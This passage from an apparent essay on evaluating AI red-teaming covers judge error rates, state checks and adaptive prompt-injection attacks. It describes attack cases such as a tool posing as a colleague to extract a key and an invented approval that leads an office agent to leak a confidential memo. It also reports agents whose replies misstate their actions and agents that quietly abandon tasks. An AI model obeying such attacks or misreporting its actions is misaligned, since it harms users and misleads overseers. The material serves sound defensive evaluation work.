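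The team's choice of attempts is a further complication. For the two models with the most successful attacks, it drew 400 attempts, balanced between those the evaluators had flagged and those they had not. Balancing is an efficient way to collect violations to study, but it can make a judge's miss rate look far too low. In an invented run of 10,000 responses, a judge flags 500, all correctly. Labeling 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses then turns up 10 violations among the unflagged ones. In this sample, the judge missed 10 of 210 violations, or about 5%. But if 5% of all 9,500 unflagged responses are violations, it missed 475 of 975 in the full run, or nearly half. Anyone applying a published miss rate to another run needs to know whether it was weighted to correct for balanced sampling.

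The choice of judge can also affect a tool's results more than the differences the tool is supposed to measure. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several turns, compared two judges with human labels on five target models. Llama Guard, a classifier made for this purpose, flagged many harmless answers. GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed with the human labels less often, especially on responses from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers tried two more recent judges on those two targets, the attack success rates differed by about 30%.

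*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack that misled judges on one target did not necessarily mislead them on another, because the effect depended on how the target responded to it. In its test set, half of the responses for every pairing of attack and target were harmful, so a judge could score 50% by guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, single judges' scores had no consistent relationship with human ratings. An error rate measured on an older model, or with a different attack, may therefore be a poor guide to a new run. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compares classifiers with human labels and reports false positives and false negatives separately. Readers need at least that breakdown to correct a rate.

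Many teams use several judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, shows why this is risky. The study ran 45 deliberately difficult tasks on a small model, and three language models judged whether each response was a failure. Any two judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance, was nonetheless slightly below zero. Its formula is

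> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two judges would reach if each handed out its usual share of verdicts at random. For one pair the observed agreement was 0.867 and the chance agreement 0.873, so κ was about −0.05. Nearly every response was a failure, and two judges who call nearly everything a failure will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at.

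The individual votes are more informative than either statistic. The three judges cast only seven "pass" votes in total and disagreed on seven responses. Each disagreement requires at least one pass, so no two judges passed the same response. The published percentages fit the 30 tasks of the pilot study rather than the full 45, for which agreement would be 87% to 91%, but the argument is the same for both. This is a small study by one author, and nobody else has validated its definitions of correct behaviour, but the arithmetic applies to any lopsided set of verdicts.

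Clean runs have the opposite imbalance, since most responses are not violations. If one response in 100 is a violation, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a careful human reader 99% of the time. High overall agreement is therefore almost no evidence for a result of zero. The relevant measure is the share of real violations that the judge catches.

### What missed successes do to a clean result

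Call that share *t*, and suppose the judge raises no false alarms. If attacks succeed at a true rate *p*, the judge flags each attempt with probability *tp*. A clean result in *n* independent attempts then has probability (1 − tp)^n, and setting this to 5% as before gives

> upper limit for p ≈ 3 / (t · n)

The shop has to divide both the ordinary limit and the number of clean prompts it needs for a given limit by *t*. The next table applies some of the measured error rates to the shop's result of 0 in 520.

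| Share of violations caught | Where the share comes from | Upper limit for 0 in 520 | Clean prompts needed for a limit of 0.57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect judge | 0.57% | 520 |
| 88.6% | *AI Security Leaderboard*, cybersecurity | 0.65% | 587 |
| 67% | *AI Security Leaderboard*, biology | 0.86% | 777 |
| 63% | garak's worst case in Brokman and colleagues, if the 37% is a miss rate | 0.91% | 826 |
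| 10% | Invented | 5.7% | 5,200 |

A judge that misses a third of all violations raises the shop's limit by only half. Missed successes have a larger effect on the chance of passing a bad system. If the true rate is 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts comes back clean about 0.5% of the time with a perfect judge and 3.0% of the time when *t* is 67%. A clean run is also weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 when the judge misses successes. It divides the odds of that rate, relative to a rate half as high, by about 14 if the judge is perfect but by less than 6 if *t* is 67%.

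False alarms are much less worrying here. If the judge had flagged three harmless replies, someone at the shop could have read them and cleared the assistant in a few minutes. But a successful attack that the judge misses looks like the hundreds that really failed, so nobody has a reason to read it.

The formula treats *t* as known, but the shop has to estimate it from responses that contain violations, and nobody has found any in a clean run. The positive control can provide such responses. Suppose the test copy of the assistant, with its entitlement check switched off, issues 30 undeserved refunds and the judge flags 20 of them. The estimate of *t* is then 67%, but the result is compatible with a true value as low as 49%. With *t* at 49%, the shop's limit becomes 1.2%.

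Using a single *t* also assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch every kind of violation. The biology and cybersecurity figures show that this chance differs between subjects, and it probably differs within them too. If the judge catches every refund that the assistant announces and none that it issues silently, its average chance of catching a violation depends on how common silent refunds are on the control, and that may differ from the real assistant. More prompts would lower the limit for announced refunds but not for silent ones. To detect silent refunds, the shop needs a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's reply.

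### When the reply and the action differ

In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field in the booking record is still empty. A judge that reads only the conversation might pass this run. In a security test, the same behaviour would produce a false alarm, because the agent would be reporting a harmful action it had not taken.

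The opposite case, in which an agent takes a forbidden action but leaves it out of its reply, is more dangerous because it hides a success for the red team. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) built separate pipelines to test agents on the same data-leak scenarios. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe throughout. When the institutes' staff read the conversations, they found agents whose claims did not match their actions and gaps in how the automated judges interpreted the runs. Agents often mishandled data in runs where they completed the task, and a judge that only checked whether the user got what they wanted would have passed those runs.

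*REDAgentBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference. It contains 1,661 attack cases in five simulated services: a workspace, e-mail, a browser, a bank and external files. In 761 of them the attack is in the user's message, in 500 it exploits the platform that runs the agent, and in 400 it arrives through outside tools or data. The verdict is based on the receipts that each service writes when it carries out a request and on changes in the service's final state. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran six models in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and passing on their results).

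Daniel Vaughan, who summarises the results on his blog about the coding agent Codex, reports an average attack success rate of 65.69%. Judges that read only the transcripts reported rates 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than the state checks. Relative to the average rate, these judges missed a net 12% to 18% of the violations, so Vaughan's estimate of one in nine (about 11%) is slightly too low. If the judges also raised false alarms, they must have missed correspondingly more real violations.

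These correspond to values of *t* from 82% to 88%, which would raise the shop's limit to at most 0.70%. But nearly two thirds of the attacks in *REDAgentBench* succeeded, and a well-defended agent's violations may be of a different kind. For example, an assistant that has learned to refuse undeserved refunds in conversation could have mostly silent violations left.

Another reported result suggests why reading text isn't enough. In 17.92% of the confirmed harmful actions, the agent had first stated the rule that applied. Under the strictest definition, which covers 5.48% of these actions, the agent acknowledged that the action was still prohibited and then carried it out. A judge looking for signs of caution would find them in these runs, even though the agent went on to take the harmful action.

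Even with state checks, a summary needs a clear denominator. Vaughan's table for one model, Qwen-plus, lists 1,162 harmful actions with the Hermes harness (69.9%) and 1,014 with Codex (61.1%). For the third harness, OpenClaw, it lists 1,001 harmful actions and a rate of 66.6%, but 1,001 out of 1,661 cases is 60.3%. The count may be a typo for 1,106, or the rate may leave out about 160 cases that did not run properly. If the count is right and all the cases ran, OpenClaw was the safest of the three harnesses, not the second safest. The gap of almost nine points between Hermes and Codex is more reliable, and since both used the same model, it supports treating the harness as part of the target.

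*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a separate verifier for every case. Each test consists of a violation to look for, a starting state, and the verifier, a short program that checks whether the violation took place. The verifier can read tool calls, the agent's replies and the state of the environment, but it confirms a violation only from actions the agent carried out and their observable effects. The framework also runs agents under benign conditions, which is a useful control because a violation reported without an attack reflects either an ordinary mistake by the agent or a bug in the verifier.

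### GreyZone

GreyZone, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, compares red-teaming tools, whereas most agent benchmarks compare targets. It contains 46 attack scenarios and 10 open-source applications that other developers built for real use, including a coding agent, an online shop, a trading agent and a smart home. Each scenario fixes the starting state, the security policy, the violation the attacker wants, what the attacker may do, and the state check that decides the outcome, but leaves the method of attack to the tool.

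In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post product reviews in an online shop but can't read anybody's orders. A customer asks a buying agent to read the reviews and summarise recent orders. The attack succeeds if the agent e-mails the customer's data to the seller, and the check searches the outgoing mail for that data. The agent's claim to have sent it would not count.

The checks use administrative access that neither the attacker nor the agent has. They compare the application with a baseline that must be taken at the right time. In the banking application, the attacker plants records before the agent begins its task. The check takes its baseline after the planting, because an earlier baseline could cause the attacker's records to be attributed to the agent. GreyZone stores each tool's verdict separately so that researchers can examine where the verdict differs from the state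 check.

Zhou and colleagues have not yet reported that comparison. GreyZone can connect to Promptfoo, Dreadnode's platform, PyRIT and DeepTeam, but the only runs reported so far are the two with Promptfoo on the coding agent and the office assistant. Zhou and colleagues give the state-check results for these runs but not Promptfoo's verdicts, so the runs show what such a check can establish but not how often Promptfoo is wrong.

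In the run on the coding agent, Promptfoo posed as a colleague called Alice. The agent refused her first request for the secret key, but offered the key's length and a hash prefix (the first few characters of a fingerprint calculated from the key) for comparison. The researchers blacked out the prefix in their screenshot, so the agent's first reply did contain it. Some of Alice's nine later messages asked for the key in another form. The researchers searched all ten replies for the credential values and found no match. A second check, based on the execution trace, also classified the attack as unsuccessful.

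Both verdicts are correct under the scenario's definition of a violation, which is disclosing an actual credential value. Nobody could reconstruct a long random key from the hash prefix, but someone with a list of candidate keys could use the prefix and the length to rule out most of them. A company that forbids disclosing any information derived from a key would count the first reply as a violation, and a search for the full value would miss it. State checks are better evidence than a judge's reading of the reply, but they detect only the violations they were written to find. A search for the plain text could also miss a key that the agent had posted in another encoding, which was one of the things Alice asked for.

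In the other episode, the confidential memo concerned a company takeover and contained a maximum bid, a contact and a deadline. Promptfoo played an ordinary member of a group chat that included the office assistant, Morty. Morty refused for three rounds and kept asking for proof of authorisation. In round four, Promptfoo invented an approval, and Morty accepted it without checking with the supposed approver. In round five, Morty got all three details from the second agent, which held the memo, and posted them in the group.

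The state check found the values in three places: the messages between the two agents, a file in the group's workspace, and the reply itself. The policy forbids the second agent's information from reaching anybody else, so the transfer to Morty would have counted as a violation even if Morty had not passed it on. A company worried only about what ordinary staff can read would want the check to require that the values appear in the file or the reply. Both standards give the same result in this run, because the memo leaked by all three routes.

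The attacker was allowed five messages, and the leak came in the fifth. With a limit of four, the same run would have ended with no violation and a record full of refusals and requests for authorisation. The coding agent held out for ten messages, but this does not show that it is more secure than Morty, because the two runs differed in the application, the secret, the number of messages and one of the models. Zhou and colleagues say that the cases do not establish how services compare, and the statistics support this. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and one failure with a rate from 0% to 97.5%. The study also included only one tool, so its results cannot be used to rank tools.

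### Resisted, undelivered or unknown

A run without a verified violation can mean that the target resisted the attack, that the attack never reached it, or that the records are too incomplete to tell. To distinguish these cases, Zhou and colleagues record the status of each run next to the result of the state check. The cases are easy to confuse when attacks travel through documents, reviews or e-mail, because the agent may never read the text that the attacker placed there. A log entry showing that somebody posted a malicious review is evidence of placement, but evidence of delivery requires a record that the buying agent opened the review.

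Suppose the shop repeats its test with 520 e-mails and compares the refund ledger before and after each one. In 400 cases, the log shows that the assistant opened the e-mail, and the ledger shows no refund. Seventy e-mails never left the queue because of a fault in the test setup. In the remaining 50 cases, the assistant opened the e-mail, but the ledger failed to copy, and it is too late to reconstruct what happened.

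The assistant resisted 400 attacks, which gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the attack success rate. The 70 undelivered e-mails are no evidence about the assistant, so they should be left out of the count and sent again. The 50 unknown outcomes could include successful attacks. If the copy failed because the assistant was writing to the ledger, these could be the cases with a refund. At worst, all 50 attacks succeeded, and the true count is 50 in 450 delivered attacks, or 11%. Readers can weigh this possibility if the report gives "0 in 400, with 50 unknown", but not if it gives "0 in 520".

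If a spam filter had stopped the 70 e-mails, they would count as resisted only if customers' messages pass through the same filter. The same applies to the content filters that some tools run into. Even if customers' messages do pass through the spam filter, the shop wouldn't know how the assistant treats a message that gets past it, and an outsider with weeks to try will probably get one through.

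Even an attack that reaches the assistant may be too weak to test it. A clumsy e-mail that the assistant opens and ignores counts as resisted, but it would also have failed against a much weaker assistant. A benchmark with fixed scenarios could eventually help identify weak attacks. If another tool could repeatedly obtain the coding agent's key from the same starting state, also using ten messages, Promptfoo's failure to get it would be evidence of a weak attack. The absence of the key from the agent's ten replies would then be much weaker evidence of security.

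## Experiments that change the attacker

Evaluators can measure how much a weak attack makes a target look safer than it is by keeping the target fixed and changing one part of the threat model. Most such studies since 2025 test agents against planted content, and many use AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an agent uses simulated tools for office work, banking, travel booking or team messaging. Each test pairs a harmless task from the user with an attack goal hidden in material the agent reads, and a program checks the state of the simulated application afterward.

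### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then used a random sample of office tasks to develop new attacks on this model and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three settings other than office work, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the application.

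Anyone who saw only the 11% could reasonably have concluded that the upgrade had nearly solved the problem. The metadata field for the attack set's origin would have shown them that the old attacks were not written with the upgraded model in mind.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change the prompt, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of adaptive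 attacks. To interpret the original results, readers would have needed a field in each paper stating whether the attacks were adaptive.

These are success rates for a powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and their search received each filter's confidence score after every try. The shop's outsider sees only the replies to his e-mails, so the 71% is not an estimate of how often he would get past the same filter.

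On a selected subset of tests, the search succeeded in 69% and human red-teamers in 100%. The red-teamers were competing in a contest with over 500 participants, and a test counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The difference therefore reflects both human ingenuity and the large number of attempts.

*AutoDojo* (2026) avoids that problem by giving every attack the same number of runs against the target. Against an undefended agent, its own adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier attack. With one filter in place, the rates fell to 33.4% and 5.7%. The comparison still favours the new attack somewhat, since it starts from the results of two of the older ones.

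Some defences hold up under adaptive attack. Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model, held *AutoDojo*'s attack to a 7.7% success rate. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers had reported about 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks. Their estimate was a little low, but far more accurate than the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned, probably because the developers had tried to break their own defence.

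### One attempt and many

CAISI also measured the effect of retries. Its five attack goals ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so in some cases the attack must have failed nearly every time.

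The average success rate of 57% also does not show which goals the attacks achieved most often. Running a malicious script often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the user's computer, while stealing files rarely succeeded but would do great damage. Readers would need the success rate and number of attempts for each goal to tell whether the agent mostly sent harmless e-mails or mostly ran malicious scripts.

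*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 80 pairs of user task and attack goal. The best attack succeeded at least once on 30.0% of the pairs, but in only 4.7% of executions. The lower figure alone would make the agent seem fairly robust.

The paper describes the 30.0% as the result of four attempts, but an attempt can't mean a single execution, because with an average success rate of 4.7%, four executions per pair could break at most 18.8% of the pairs. Hofer and colleagues generated four attacks and ran each six times, so they presumably counted a pair as broken if any of 24 executions succeeded. A metadata field reading "executions per goal: 24" would be clearer than "attempts: 4", which would have misled even a careful reader.

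Adaptive attackers usually get more tries than fixed attacks do, which makes it hard to tell how much the adaptation contributes. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, separate the two effects. They attacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in 96 scenarios with content planted in business software:

| Attacker | Share of scenarios with a success |
|---|---|
| One planted text, tried once | 55.2% |
| The same text, tried up to three times | 68.8% |
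| Up to three tries, with a new text after each failure | 77.1% |

Plain repetition accounts for 13.6 of the 21.9 percentage points between the first row and the last. The remaining 8.3 points have a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21, so adaptation may have added nothing in this experiment. This result is compatible with the large effects found by Nasr and colleagues, because three tries leave little room to adapt and Dingeto and Leeney had selected scenarios in which Haiku had already failed at least partly. This selection also makes their rates too high to describe attacks in general. To interpret a rate from such a test, a reader needs to know the number of tries, whether the text changed between them, and how the evaluators chose the scenarios.

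The paper's main comparison covers eight models and 215 scenarios, with attack success rates from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 14 of Sonnet's scenarios, the attack generator never produced a usable attack. The paper says in one place that it excludes such cases and in another that it counts them as failed attacks. The published 32.1% matches 69 successes in 215 scenarios, but no whole number of successes in the remaining 201, so the paper seems to have counted the 14 cases as attacks that Sonnet resisted. Without them, Sonnet's rate would be 34.3%. The difference is small, but the mistake is the same as with the hotel's twelve timeouts. Outsiders who submit a system to this benchmark receive success rates but no attack traces. This keeps the scenarios out of training data, but it also prevents submitters from checking for such cases themselves.

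### What the attacker can do and know

Red-teaming tools often use a language model to write their attacks, and the choice of model can determine the result. Hofer and colleagues changed only the attacking model, from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5. The success rate of attacks meant to work across many tasks rose from 0.4% to 4.7% against a GPT-5 target. A team that used the cheaper attacking model to save money would have reported an almost perfect defence. The metadata should therefore include the name and version of both the attacking model and the target.

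Attacks developed on another model can be just as misleading. Hofer and colleagues optimised attacks on a small open model and then sent them to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where fewer than 2% succeeded. The metadata should name the model each attack was developed on.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested a defence that compares two runs of the agent to detect planted instructions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence and 95% of the time with full details. A report on a "black-box" test should therefore specify whether the attacker knew which safeguards were in place.

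*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured two further attacker advantages. A group of cooperating AI agents searched for attacks in 100 scenarios. An attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries per scenario when the target's reasoning was hidden, but it succeeded in 8 scenarios when it could read that reasoning.

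The other advantage was memory. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and Argon as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 65 scenarios when the attacker started each one without stored strategies, and in 95 when it could add what had worked in earlier scenarios to a shared collection. Few reports would mention whether the attacker carried lessons from one goal to the next, but a real attacker surely would. Sharing strategies also means that the scenarios are not independent trials.

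### Direct chat and planted content

Few experiments compare access routes. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents with malicious instructions from the user in chat and with malicious content planted in material the agents read. They judged success by the state of the application. Their baseline attacker succeeded 73.1% of the time through chat and 49.4% through planted content. A stronger attacker reached 76.0% and 56.8%.

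The results for single agents do not show that a chat test is harder to pass than a planted-content test, so an assistant that passes a chat test may still be vulnerable to planted content. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the baseline attacker did much better through chat (42.5%) than through planted content (26.8%), but the stronger attacker did almost equally well through both (43.5% and 43.0%). In a smaller experiment on GPT-5.1, attacks did better through planted content (82%) than through chat (71%). The two tests may also differ in their goals, so the route alone may not explain these differences.

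The stronger attacker's overall success rate of 63.2% does not show any of this. Judging by the figures for the two routes, about two thirds of the tests used planted content, and a different mix would have produced a different total for the same agents. Readers therefore need the field that records each attack's route.

### Whether newer systems changed the picture

By late 2026, fixed attacks had become a poor test of the best models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the reverse. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of contest attacks for their own reports. Kurakin and colleagues state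 that attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

A reader who saw only that 1% might think that planted instructions no longer work. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with attackers of different strength. The table gives the number of scenarios out of 100 in which at least one try succeeded:

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
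|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

Newer models did improve. The same attacker with the same budget succeeded in 97 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and in only 13 against Argon, so the rates above 90% from 2025 are no guide to the strongest current models. But the result still depends heavily on the attacker. A weaker attacker's 0 in 100 gives an upper limit of about 3% by the rule of three, but that limit applies only to that attacker, and a better one then succeeded in 13 scenarios. To recognize that limitation, a reader would again need to know the attacking model and the number of tries.

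The 34 successes do not mean that Argon would carry out a third of all harmful requests planted in its e-mail. The attack goals were random harmless actions, which a model may perform even if it would refuse a dangerous one. The researchers had also switched off all defences outside the model. However, the harmless goals may make the result more relevant to the shop, because issuing a refund is an ordinary action for its assistant, and nothing about the action shows that this customer isn't entitled to one.

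### The coverage grid

If a change of attacker can turn 0 into 13, the shop should attach its result only to the attackers it tested. A coverage grid makes this visible:

1. List the attack goals in the threat model, and for each goal the access routes, the levels of attacker knowledge and the budgets.
2. Write down every combination, including any that the tool tested but the threat model does not contain.
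3. Mark a combination as tested if matching attacks reached the target and somebody checked the outcome against the success criterion. Mark it as partly tested if the attacks matched but the check could miss some violations. Mark everything else as untested.
4. Write the result, with its number of attempts and unknown outcomes, into the tested combinations. A partial result needs its limitation beside it, and an untested combination gets no number.

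The shop has one goal, an undeserved refund. Two routes, two levels of knowledge and two budgets make eight combinations. After the run of 520 chat prompts, and assuming that all of them asked for refunds and used only public information, the grid looks like this:

| Route and knowledge | Fixed text, one try | Weeks of tries, adapted to the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, public information | Partly tested: 0 in 490, silent refunds not checked | Untested |
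| Chat, knows the refund rules | Untested | Untested |
| E-mail, public information | Untested | Untested |
| E-mail, knows the refund rules | Untested | Untested |

The outsider belongs somewhere in the lower right of the grid, depending on how much he learns about the rules. Testing more chat prompts would improve the estimate in the top left but add no data to his part.

The later run of 520 e-mails with ledger checks would fill one more combination. If the e-mails were fixed texts based on public information, "E-mail, public information, one try" would count as tested, with a result of 0 in 400 and another 50 unknown. The 70 e-mails that never left the queue would not appear.

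A success can safely be carried over to untested combinations with stronger attackers, since somebody with more knowledge and more tries could do the same thing. A clean result carries over to weaker attackers only if the test found the best attack available to the stronger one, and real tools don't always find it. In the experiment by Hofer and colleagues on GPT-5, attacks tailored to the exact task and data broke about 14% of the pairs, while attacks designed without that knowledge broke 30.0%. The better-informed attacker did worse, presumably because its search settled on narrower attacks. A clean result from the lower right would therefore be good evidence about the other e-mail combinations, but the shop should still label any conclusion about them as an inference.

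No test can cover every attacker, so a grid will always have holes, and no system can be shown to be safe against all of them. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The shop can still make a true and useful claim if it limits the claim to the attackers it tested: "In 400 delivered e-mails with fixed texts, each sent once by a sender without inside knowledge, the assistant issued no undeserved refund; the outcome of 50 more is unknown." A cleverer attacker who succeeds next month would not refute this claim, because it covers only the stated threat model.

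The narrow claim may not be enough to justify a launch. The owners can test the missing combinations, starting with adapted e-mails over several weeks. They can also change the application so that fewer combinations are possible, for example by having an employee approve any refund after a customer's second request. The outsider would then have two tries instead of weeks of them, unless he can get more by writing from a new address. The owners would have to test that too.

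## What re-reading logs and auditing records has found

Filling the gaps in a coverage grid takes new attacks, but evaluators can often learn more from runs they already have. Several studies have re-examined stored runs to check whether the published scores were right. Most of these studies concern capability benchmarks, in which an agent tries to complete a task and a grader that wrongly fails a completed task makes the agent look less capable than it is. Such errors matter in red-teaming too, but there they usually make the agent look better than it is, as when a judge misses a successful attack and a vulnerable agent appears safe.

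### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass/fail records can't support most of the conclusions people draw from them. They read hundreds of agent logs, compared their findings with reports from safety organisations, and sorted the problems into three groups.

In the first group, the score is a poor measure of what the agent can do. Some scores are too high because the agent found the answers. Some agents that were supposed to research answers online copied them from the benchmark's dataset, and others that were asked to fix a bug looked up the fix in a later version of the code. Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark by 16%, and researchers improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing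 software packages.

In the second group, the score is accurate but predicts little about practical use. For example, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the bug fixes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. In the third group, the score does not reflect harmful actions. A coding agent that fails because of a typo gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

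Low scores caused by broken equipment are the most worrying for a red team. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. If the refund tool in the shop's test copy were broken, every attack would fail, and the assistant would look secure even if it wasn't.

### Flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

For their own study, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, which consists of 50 customer-service tasks for an imaginary airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes bookings in a database while following a written policy. The researchers evaluated 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used a strict score called pass^5, which is the probability that five runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task,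 the estimate for that task is

> C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

or the share of all possible groups of five runs in which every run succeeded. A Top-1 rate rewards a single success, whereas pass^5 punishes a single failure. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time gets only about 0.33.

The researchers first looked for suspicious patterns, such as tasks that agents completed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used these patterns to write instructions for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read failed runs together with the policy and the answer key and judged whether each failing grade was deserved. The researchers then checked all 50 tasks themselves and found flaws in 25. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. In one task, a programming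 error made the grader reject correct actions.

Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent had earned the equivalent of 10.4 tasks out of 50 before the removal, and 10 out of 25 after it. The 25 flawed tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task, and nearly all of the failures on them were poor evidence about the agents.

The 40.0% could still be too high, because the two models had instructions to skip any run the benchmark had marked as a success. They could therefore find unfairly hard tasks but not ones that were too easy. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about a separate audit, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. This is presumably because the right response to many requests is to leave the booking unchanged.

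A second result is more relevant to the shop. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers had a language model search these runs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

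The benchmark score doesn't show this difference because it counts all failures the same. An agent that can't find a booking and an agent that gives an undeserved refund both fail the task, but only the second costs the airline money. The factor of four is a rough figure, since it comes from only thirteen tasks and assumes that the automated judge was equally accurate on both models. Even so, a shop choosing between these two models by benchmark score could easily have picked the one that an outsider could exploit more easily.

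### Three objections to reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially as tasks get longer. This is convincing for shortcuts but less so for their own case study, where comparing the answer key with the policy should have revealed many of the flaws before anyone ran an agent. Designers seem to make such checks too rarely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had tasks that didn't properly test the intended ability, seven had graders that didn't reliably establish success, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting.

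Others object that only outcomes matter. They argue that getting the job done by an unexpected route is also a capability, and that separate tests can check for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the software or the environment. When an attack succeeds, the objection is stronger than they allow, because an undeserved refund is a loss however the outsider obtained it. The objection is much weaker when an attack fails. An attack that failed because the assistant misspelled an order number may well work next time, and only the log can show whether that happened or the assistant recognised the attack and refused.

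The most serious practical objection to log analysis is that it relies on language models to read millions of words that nobody could read themselves, and those models make mistakes too. They also cost money that could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

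GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. A team that relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out nearly half of the sound tasks. The researchers avoided this by checking the tasks by hand, which is feasible for 50 tasks but not for 50,000 attack logs. Human review isn't perfect either, since an earlier manual review by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

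### Checking an automated log reader

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for analysing logs. Researchers choose a question, collect the logs in a searchable database, and read some of them. They then narrow the question to something observable, build an automated tool to detect it, and compare the tool's output with human judgments. Only then do they use the results.

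People often skip the obvious step of reading a few logs first. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. Its error messages included a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later.

Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that each model attempted ten times, with unexpectedly poor results. In some logs, agents called a step too dangerous or quietly gave up halfway, so the poor results were partly due to unwillingness rather than lack of skill. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals that were phrased differently. So the researchers had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a complete refusal, with a separate category for agents that avoided the task without openly refusing.

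To validate such a reader, people label a sample that covers every category, including runs that passed and runs that failed, ideally without seeing the reader's verdicts. If the reader reports only detections, they must also examine runs that it did not flag. The usual summary of the comparison is the F1 score:

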